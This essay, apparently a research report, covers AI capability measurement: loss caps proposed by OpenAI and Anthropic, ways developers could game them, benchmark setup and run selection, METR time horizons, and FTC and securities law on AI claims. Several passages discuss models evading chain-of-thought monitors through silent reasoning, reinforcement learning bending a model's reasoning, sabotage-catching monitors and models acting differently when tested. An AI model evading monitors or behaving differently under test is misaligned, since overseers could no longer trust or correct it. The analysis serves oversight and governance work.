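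Regulators can monitor computation more easily than loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can track which companies are planning them. They can't infer a model's loss from its electricity use. To measure loss, they would need access to the pretrained model before any further training, and the developer would have to admit that the model exists.

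Loss may also be directly relevant to Pachocki's milestone. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, for signs of bad intentions. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor has nothing to read. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower loss consistently goes with more of this silent ability. Loss could therefore be a reasonable warning sign for this one danger even if it is a poor measure of overall capability. It would be imperfect because changes to a model's architecture can also increase what it does silently.

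### Equal loss, unequal models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

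Kaplan compared loss with AECI, the capability index that METR used in its investigation of Anthropic. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. This method assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. A model tested on only some of the benchmarks can still get a score, just as two students who sat different exams can be compared if enough other students sat both. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

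oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply:

| Model | Approximate loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason at length. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed at the start of 2025 not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. GPT-5, at 0.893, would also have been within the limit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its own models, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

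Loss is the clearest current example of a precise number that may track the wrong thing. Two engineers with the same model, text and procedure would agree on it to three decimal places, which is much closer agreement than anyone can hope for with "most economically valuable work". Yet on Kaplan's figures, ranking by loss puts o3 and GPT-4.5 in the wrong order.

Although outsiders cannot recalculate AECI and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, public evidence supports Kaplan on this point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on Epoch's own index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between November 2023 and December 2025.

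A study of models that anyone can download suggests how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date. For a given loss, newer models scored 6.9 points higher per year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (6.9 / 13.3) would have continued even if loss had stayed fixed, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

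On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks the result may not carry over to the leading private models, especially once a cap makes later training the main way to improve. Developers would then put more money and people into later training, which could raise the 52%. They might also run out of improvements that work without a better pretrained model, which would lower it. Either way, halving the pace could be worth doing, but the public would be badly misled if it believed the cap had stopped progress.

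Developers could address this drawback by adding a limit on capability, tested after all training, and stopping at whichever limit a model reached first. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for this. The capability tests would have to cover the finished system, with its tools and full computing budget, because o1's advantage over GPT-4o comes from reasoning that pretraining loss does not measure.

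### Moving the number

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can shift the loss through their choices in training and evaluation, such as how they divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole file add up to 900 for each. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90. If another company's splits it into 1,250, its model has a loss of 0.72 and would look far more advanced.

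On the day of the proposal, Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would place its models much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that adjusting for this was easy. They are right that the adjustment is easy, because an evaluator can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov used a measure that does not depend on the tokens. Davidmanheim answered that people proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

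The choice of text also matters, because a model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspected that this might partly explain the shape of OpenAI's curve. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring because they were much the same for code, web pages and a mixture of other text. But OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but cannot tell which company is ahead, and therefore which one a given limit would stop first.

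Developers could also game a limit deliberately, since it would give them a reason to raise their model's loss. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. A subtler change would be enough to beat a limit. Suppose a developer trains its model to give semicolons a probability of one in a million, and semicolons make up 1% of the tokens in the test code. Each semicolon adds about 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average loss per token by about 0.14. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score 0.84, roughly level with GPT-5.5, and the developer could undo the change in later training.

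A developer could also exploit the word "pretraining". It could declare pretraining finished at a loss just above the limit, then keep training the model on ordinary text under another name. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the lowest loss the model reaches at any stage.

A common test set held by a third party would prevent most of the innocent differences and some of the gaming. The third party would collect recent text of several kinds, keep it secret, and replace it regularly. It would standardize the formatting and the amount of earlier text the model sees before each prediction, then report the loss per character. To catch the semicolon trick, it could look for individual tokens with implausibly low probabilities, or train the model briefly on ordinary text and see whether the loss suddenly dropped. These tests require access to the raw model and its probabilities,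 which developers guard closely, so they might have to run on the developers' own computers.

Even if developers all measured loss honestly and in the same way, the scale would be hard to interpret. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the avoidable loss (0.06 / 0.16). If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13% (0.06 / 0.46). Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore permit much larger jumps in capability as models neared the minimum.

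### A more dangerous path

The third drawback follows from the first. If developers are not allowed to lower their loss, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki had already described one danger in *An Alien Mind*. After enough training on very hard objectives, a model whose thinking seems well-intentioned may learn to bend that thinking to reach the goal.

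Yet lower loss is also dangerous because it lets models do more without writing down their reasoning. A model with a capped loss and a lot of reinforcement learning might still have to reason in writing that people could read, but the extra training might make that writing less trustworthy. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. Developers could investigate by comparing models that reached the same overall capability through either better pretraining or more reinforcement learning, and measuring how often monitors catch each kind when it misbehaves. As a first step, draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its models' loss relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning. OpenAI has done so.

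If Kaplan is right about the danger, a limit on loss should come with a limit on reinforcement learning. Developers could cap the computation they use for it, but this would encourage them to make training more efficient, which weakens any cap on computation. They could instead set a minimum score on tests of monitoring and stop training when a model falls below it, whatever its loss. This addresses the problem more directly, but it depends on models behaving the same way when they recognise a test.

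### Several measures, and permission to continue

Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan also proposes sharing data with OpenAI and others, and embedding outside evaluators in the companies, much as METR's staff worked inside Anthropic that autumn. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to choose a favourable test set or redefine pretraining, because they could see what it was doing.

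If an agreement used several measures, a developer that inflated its loss could still fail the capability test. But the measures will sometimes disagree, so the agreement would have to specify whether crossing the limit on one is enough to require a stop. If developers had to stop only after crossing every limit, a company could continue by gaming the easiest measure. Each measure also has its own problems. METR's estimates of Anthropic's research speed, for example, changed with the choice of baseline. The two companies' proposals are closer than the exchange suggests, since Pachocki also wants other measurements and had called in September for safety requirements that outside auditors or governments could enforce. Kaplan adds a proposal to place evaluators inside the companies from the start.

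The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had urged Anthropic to publish its pretraining losses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), he argued that comparability between companies did not matter much at first, because the trend within each company was the most useful part. Anthropic's curve shows outsiders that trend. He also complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative, a complaint that Kaplan's list partly addresses.

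Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, opposes limits of this type altogether. He argues that if companies stop training stronger models but continue their research, they will build up better methods, and capability could jump as soon as the limit lifts or a rival steals them. He prefers caps on computing or mandatory delays before deployment. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that limiting pretraining alone would not be enough.

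Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to continue. A company at the limit would have a strong incentive to claim it had reached the monitoring milestone, and Pachocki's example, "the development of a successor to CoT monitors", does not specify how well the successor must work. An operational definition might require a new monitor to catch 95% of the sabotage attempts that an outside team had planted in a model's work, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest work. Those figures are invented, and choosing real ones would be difficult. Without them, the companies would have to stop at an exact limit but could judge for themselves when to start again.

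## Benchmark scores as public claims

Kaplan wanted to compare models by what they can do once all their training is finished. Developers already publish such comparisons, as benchmark scores, at nearly every launch. A score can be a less definite claim about capability than it looks, even though it is a number and often comes from an outside body. In November 2026, one model scored both 100% and 70.3% on the same benchmark without either figure being a mistake.

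### The same model, 30 points apart

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal itself. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this baseline.

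ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" setup uses features the developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

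| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | Not reported |

The figures for the newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, but there are two reported scores for Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz gave 79% in November, and Faisal gave 81.2% in December. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with either figure on the standard setup, the only one on which both models have a reported score. A headline comparing Astra's 100% with Claude's 79% would report both numbers accurately but reverse the ranking. The comparison would also be poor evidence about the developers' own features, since Claude might also gain from an adapter.

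The amount of reasoning a model does is also part of the setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest effort level, 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapter, it scored highest, 99.9%, at "high", one of the middle levels. ARC Prize published results for all six levels, so readers can see that this was the best of six scores and that the lowest was 96.7%.

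OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* stated that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but did not name the setup in the same sentence. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the score to the software around the model. This overstates the software's role, because an earlier model had scored much lower with similar software.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 setup in July. According to The Decoder, that setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. When its reasoning was kept and long conversations were compressed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, ahead of the 30.2% reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

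OpenAI's comparison probably involved different games as well as a different setup. ARC Prize publishes some of its games and restricts access to a "semi-private" set. Zeng and colleagues list official scores for GPT-5.6 Sol of 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. Tripling these scores gives 23% and 40% respectively, so the 38.3% almost certainly came from the public games. Anyone who compared it with the semi-private score of 7.8% would conclude that the two settings had raised the score nearly fivefold.

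OpenAI's complaint was reasonable because customers can use these features, and a test without them may understate what the product can do. But a common interface is more useful for comparing models from different developers, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both results with labels. A precise version of OpenAI's claim would be that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games in September 2026, with the provider adapter and high reasoning effort.

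### The model tested and the model released

Two earlier disputes concerned the model itself. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better software around the model or a different selection of problems. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports ARC Prize's test of the December version on 100 private tasks. OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. The 25% score may have been accurate, but customers could not buy the system that produced it.

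In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released publicly ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its launch materials, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch.

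LMArena tightened its rules after the Llama 4 dispute and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that outsiders could examine the votes. ARC Prize announced its ARC Prize Verified programme in November 2025. By the following summer, Zeng and colleagues were using different chart markers for verified and self-reported scores, and marked their own as self-reported. These changes make it easier to tell who ran a test and on which model, but they do not show how many other results a developer had obtained before choosing one to publish.

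### The best of five runs

Suppose a model has a 45% chance of completing each task, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. On average it completes 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 (√(100 × 0.45 × 0.55)). The pass mark is about one standard deviation above the average, so the model passes by luck about 18% of the time.

If the developer runs the test k times and publishes only the best result, the model passes unless every run fails. With p as the chance of passing once,

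P(pass) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For five independent runs this is 1 − 0.82⁵, or about 64%. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can use the same method. A model with a true rate of 55% scores below 50 about 13% of the time on one run, but the lowest of five scores is below 50 about 51% of the time.

| Number of runs | 45% model passes on its best run | 45% model passes on the average | 55% model stays under on its lowest run | 55% model stays under on the average |
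|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 35% | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| 10 | 87% | Under 1% | 76% | Under 1% |

Averaging more runs makes the verdict more reliable, but letting the developer choose among them makes it less reliable. A claim should therefore state the number of runs and the decision rule before testing starts. For example, the laboratory could run the test five times and count the claim as true if the model completes at least 250 of the 500 attempts.

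A best-of-five score can also be acceptable if everyone knows that it is one, because the pass mark can be raised to compensate. Raising it from 50 to 55 would cut the 45% model's chance of passing on its best run from 64% to about 13%. But nobody can choose the right adjustment without knowing how many runs there were.

These figures assume that every attempt is independent, so they overstate how much a developer can gain from luck by repeating the same tasks. Suppose the model always completes 30 of the tasks, never completes 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 30. It still averages 45, but to reach 50 it needs 20 successes on the 30 uncertain tasks. The chance of this is about 5% on one run and 22% on the best of five. However, averaging runs on the same tasks cannot correct for an unusually easy or hard set of tasks.

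A developer gains much more by choosing the better result on each task. A model with an independent 45% chance of success on each attempt averages about 70 out of 100 if the developer retries every failed task once and counts either success (45 + 55 × 0.45). Zeng and colleagues used a related method to score about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran Claude Opus 4.8, then reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They disclosed this rule, so readers know that the score comes from two models combined with a retry policy.

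Choosing among versions of a model has a similar effect. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or 10 points on the 100-task test. In practice some variants are better than others, so part of the top variant's lead may be real, and a fresh test of that variant would show how much.

The decision rule also has to cover runs that go wrong. METR often restarts runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing, and a developer could use such faults as an excuse to discard bad scores. The tester should define a valid run in advance, decide whether each run is valid before seeing its score, and report how many runs it discarded.

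### Time horizons

METR tries to make scores easier to interpret by converting them into a length of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

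P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the model has an 80% chance only on tasks of 3 hours or less. A claim about a time horizon therefore has to include the success rate.

Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model can do any 12-hour job, because METR's professionals come to each task without the background knowledge of someone already working on the project, and most tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR uses software and human reviewers to check unusual runs for cheating before it publishes a result.

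The estimates become very uncertain near the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded on nearly all the short tasks and METR had few very long ones, many with human completion times that were estimated rather than measured. It would have been unclear whether a contract that took effect at a horizon of 8 hours, or one that took effect at 40, was in force. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

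*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found the trend much more robust than the individual horizon estimates. It varied how the calculation treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress. Two parties could therefore agree on the trend and still disagree by months about when a model crossed a given threshold.

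Even the trend has to be interpreted carefully, because equal multiples of human time are not always equal increases in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the earlier part of the trend, since the best models passed the 2-to-30-minute range long ago.

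In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. The new tasks might also soon be too easy, as earlier ones were.

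Harder tasks often depend on judgement, which a program cannot score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tests are closer to a researcher's work than programming puzzles are, but their results depend on who judges them, so two laboratories are less likely to get the same result.

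METR now bases its own verdicts on narrower evidence. In its predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this verdict mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model cheaply, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can give the verdict less weight than they would give a broad test by an evaluator with full control of its report.

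### Evidence before advertising

American law already requires sellers to have evidence for the scores they advertise for products sold to the public. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text.

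The tool may have done much better on the kind of writing it was built for. The FTC's complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, alleged that the underlying model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles and that Workado had never tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers typically submitted. Yet Workado had claimed 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice.

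Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts in the test. If 98 of every 100 texts are by people, a program that labels everything "human" is 98% accurate but never detects AI writing. An operational definition would state the mix and give separate rates for how often the tool labels AI text as human and how often it labels human text as AI.

Under the order, Workado may make claims about a covered product's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. This puts the burden of proof on the seller. A company that advertises a guessed number breaks the rule even if the number turns out to be right, because it had no evidence when it made the claim. Since a 1972 case against Pfizer, the FTC has required advertisers generally to have a reasonable basis for factual claims.

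Workado also has to keep its evidence, report on its compliance for several years and notify customers. In the customer letter, which the FTC drafted and CyberScoop quotes, Workado promises not to claim accuracy "unless we can prove" it. The company did not formally admit wrongdoing. The FTC later finalized the order, after which each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

The order does not specify how many texts a test needs or who should run it. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the standards for reliable evidence of AI performance as still developing. OpenAI could easily show that it had evidence for its 99.9%, since ARC Prize ran the test. A customer could complain only that leaving out the setup was misleading, and that complaint would be weak if the product included the features used in the test.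 The same announcement also calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which would be much harder to test. If sellers need evidence only for specific claims, they have a reason to prefer vague praise. Claims to investors raise a similar problem.

### What to publish with a score

Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader would need in order to check five common types of safety claim. They call these materials artefacts.

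| Type of claim | Example | Required artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the judging procedure, the model version and the scoring rules |
| Improvement from training | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | The training settings, the reward model used in training, the evaluation software and the original model |
| Red-team summary (experts try to elicit dangerous help) | Outside experts found no uplift above the threshold for weapons of mass destruction | The procedure, the threshold and the reasons for it, and what the test covered |
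| Resistance to manipulation | The model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards | The attempts, the principles used in training, the scoring rules and the model version |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications and the scoring criteria |

They would also require researchers to publish an inventory listing each safety claim, its scope, the artefacts behind it and any uncertainty from changes to the model or from how the testers ran it. Such an inventory would have exposed the differences between the two versions of o3 and the two versions of Llama 4. Researchers would publish the artefacts by default, and reviewers could examine a withheld artefact in confidence and rule that it was not sensitive enough to withhold.

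The list leaves room for selective reporting because it omits the number of runs and the rule for choosing among them. The proposal also leaves out purely descriptive scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Developers could adapt the list for benchmark scores by adding the task set, reasoning effort, number of runs and decision rule. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, has asked for settings and costs to be clearly reported, according to The Decoder. Cost would have been informative for Astra, whose 99.9% cost about $19,000, while its 62.7% on the standard setup cost about $26,000.

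A conference can enforce such rules only for the papers it publishes, and developers make most of their claims in launch announcements. Regulators could cover those announcements by treating the artefacts as part of the evidence a seller must hold before it advertises a score. This would add little work for a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, since ARC Prize already publishes the setups, the costs and its testing software. A developer that announces "low risk" would have to produce far more, including the qualifications of the people who reached that conclusion.

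## Securities fraud law and statements about AI

Developers' launch claims reach investors as well as customers, and investors who lose money because of a false claim may be able to sue. In the United States they mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. The rule forbids false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omitting a material fact, in connection with buying or selling securities. A court, which is independent of the developer, verifies the claim and can order the developer to hand over its internal test results. But most rulings on AI claims so far concern whether the complaint is good enough for the case to proceed.

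### What an investor must prove

Suppose a listed developer announces that its model repairs 80% of the faults in a laboratory's test, when its own records show 50%. The true figure comes out months later, and the share price falls from $100 to $80.

An investor who sues a developer for securities fraud has to show that the developer's statement was false or misleading when it was made. The error must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both how likely an uncertain event was and how much it would matter to the company. Even a 5% chance that a regulator will ban a developer's only product could therefore be material.

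The investor must also prove intent, or recklessness so extreme that it comes close to intent. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must contain specific facts that support a strong inference of one or the other. Investors normally cannot demand internal documents until a judge has found the complaint adequate, so they first need evidence from elsewhere of what the company knew, and many rely on former employees. In *Operational AI Washing*, which advises lawyers who defend such suits, King, Roman and Lucien (2026) think this is particularly hard to prove for AI because reasonable people can be wrong about how well a model will perform. They would present internal dissent as a sign of careful management, so even a leaked memo from a researcher who doubted the 80% figure might not be enough to prove intent or recklessness.

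Reliance is easier to prove if the shares trade on a public exchange, because courts presume that the price in an efficient market reflected the announcement. The investor need not have read it. Finally, the falsehood must have caused a financial loss. If the developer also reported poor earnings on the day it corrected the claim, and those earnings caused $12 of the $20 fall in the share price, the investor can recover at most $8 a share.

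An investor must establish every element of securities fraud to win. In a suit over a data engineering company's AI claims, a New Jersey judge found that the investor had not adequately pleaded falsity, intent or the cause of the loss, as Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026).

### Puffery, opinions, silence and forecasts

Four doctrines determine which statements can support a suit. The oldest doctrine concerns puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, gives the example of Align Technology, a maker of dental aligners that called China a "great growth market" and its performance there "tremendous". In 2022 a federal appeals court treated both statements as ordinary corporate optimism.

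Polek doubts that investors ignore optimistic talk about AI, and cites a 2025 study in which companies' share prices rose unusually after their first substantive AI disclosures. But because those disclosures were substantive, the study does not show that investors respond to vague optimism, and it supports the puffery doctrine at least as much as it undermines it.

In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contains a false fact, or if the company omitted facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a developer writes,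 "We believe our model is below the danger threshold," but has run no tests or knows that its own evaluators disagree, the statement may be misleading even if the developer sincerely believes it. *Omnicare* arose under a different statute, but courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that private investors can sue over half-truths, but not pure omissions, under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that new shipping rules were about to make much less useful. Investors sued because the company had not warned them, although an SEC regulation required it to discuss known trends. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. A developer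 that advertises its best benchmark score and leaves out a much lower one from the standard setup might be telling a half-truth, but investors could not sue under the same provision if it published no score at all.

Forecasts have their own protection. The 1995 Act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which include a company's plans for its products, and there are two main routes into it:

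- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ.
- The investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Recklessness, which is enough for statements about the present, is not enough here.

The statute joins these conditions with "or", and several appeals courts have read that literally to mean that good warnings protect even a forecast the company knew to be false. Congress wanted companies to share their expectations without fearing a lawsuit whenever a forecast proved wrong. A listed AI developer can therefore predict human-level systems by 2028 with little legal risk, as long as it lists the reasons they might not arrive.

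The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It covers only companies that already file reports with the SEC, which excludes most private firms. The Act also withholds protection in certain situations, including when a statement is "made in connection with an initial public offering". Companies selling shares to the public for the first time have no track record as public companies and an obvious reason to exaggerate. They can still appeal to an older, judge-made doctrine that specific warnings may make a forecast immaterial.

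### "Fully driverless" and "Level 4"

A lawsuit over self-driving cars offers a clear contrast between vague and precise wording. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise described their cars as "fully driverless" and as having reached "Level 4 autonomy". Level 4 comes from a scale published by a society of automotive engineers, and means that the car does all the driving under specified conditions without needing a person to take over. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her in October 2023, investors sued over both descriptions.

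In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" but found that the statements about Level 4 could be false. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) explains that the judge found it difficult, so early in the case, to tell whether the cars met the engineers' criteria. The two phrases conveyed much the same idea to a passenger, but only "Level 4" referred to a published standard. Pao and colleagues, who work at a law firm, expect companies to respond with "broader, less precise descriptions", a trend they call unfortunate.

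Investors lost outright in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, a challenge to what the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said about its driver-assistance technology. Jacobsen and Liu (2026), in *The rise of 'AI-washing' claims in securities class actions*, report that the judge treated "superhuman" as vague optimism and projected launch dates as protected forecasts. The judge did consider two other phrases definite enough to sue over: that the system's safety "bears out in the statistics", and a reference to "objective numbers" on the low likelihood of injury. Both phrases imply that someone has data, which could be wrong.

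An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. According to Pao and colleagues, the decision depended partly on Musk having claimed that people drive more safely with the technology than without it, not that the technology was safer than a human driver. The court also noted that Tesla had warned investors how complex the technology was, which made it harder to infer that missed deadlines were fraudulent. A company can therefore weaken the case for intent by stressing how unpredictable its technology is, and any AI developer could truthfully do so.

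GitLab, which sells tools for software developers, won a dismissal in *Dolly v. GitLab* in August 2025. National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) quotes several of the statements at issue. The claim based on "We feel good about our ability to compete" failed because the statement was vague and plainly expressed a feeling. The claim based on financial projections failed because GitLab had labelled them as forward-looking and warned that "any of the assumptions could prove inaccurate or incorrect". Almost any company could have written that warning, so if it counts as meaningful, the safe harbor's first route is very easy to satisfy.

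One of GitLab's statements was specific enough for anyone with the product to check by counting: "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers." The investors did not show that the number was wrong. Former employees said the products fell short of their publicised capabilities, but they did not identify a single feature that did. GitLab had claimed only that the 14 features existed, so it never had to prove how well they worked.

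Investors did better against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for large goods such as furniture. In January 2025 a New York judge dismissed complaints about "vague corporate-speak" but let a claim proceed over GigaCloud's statement that it used AI in its logistics. According to Jacobsen and Liu, the complaint cited accounts from nine former employees who had worked directly on the logistics systems, along with manual calculations and at least 100 IT staff, as evidence that GigaCloud was not using AI there.

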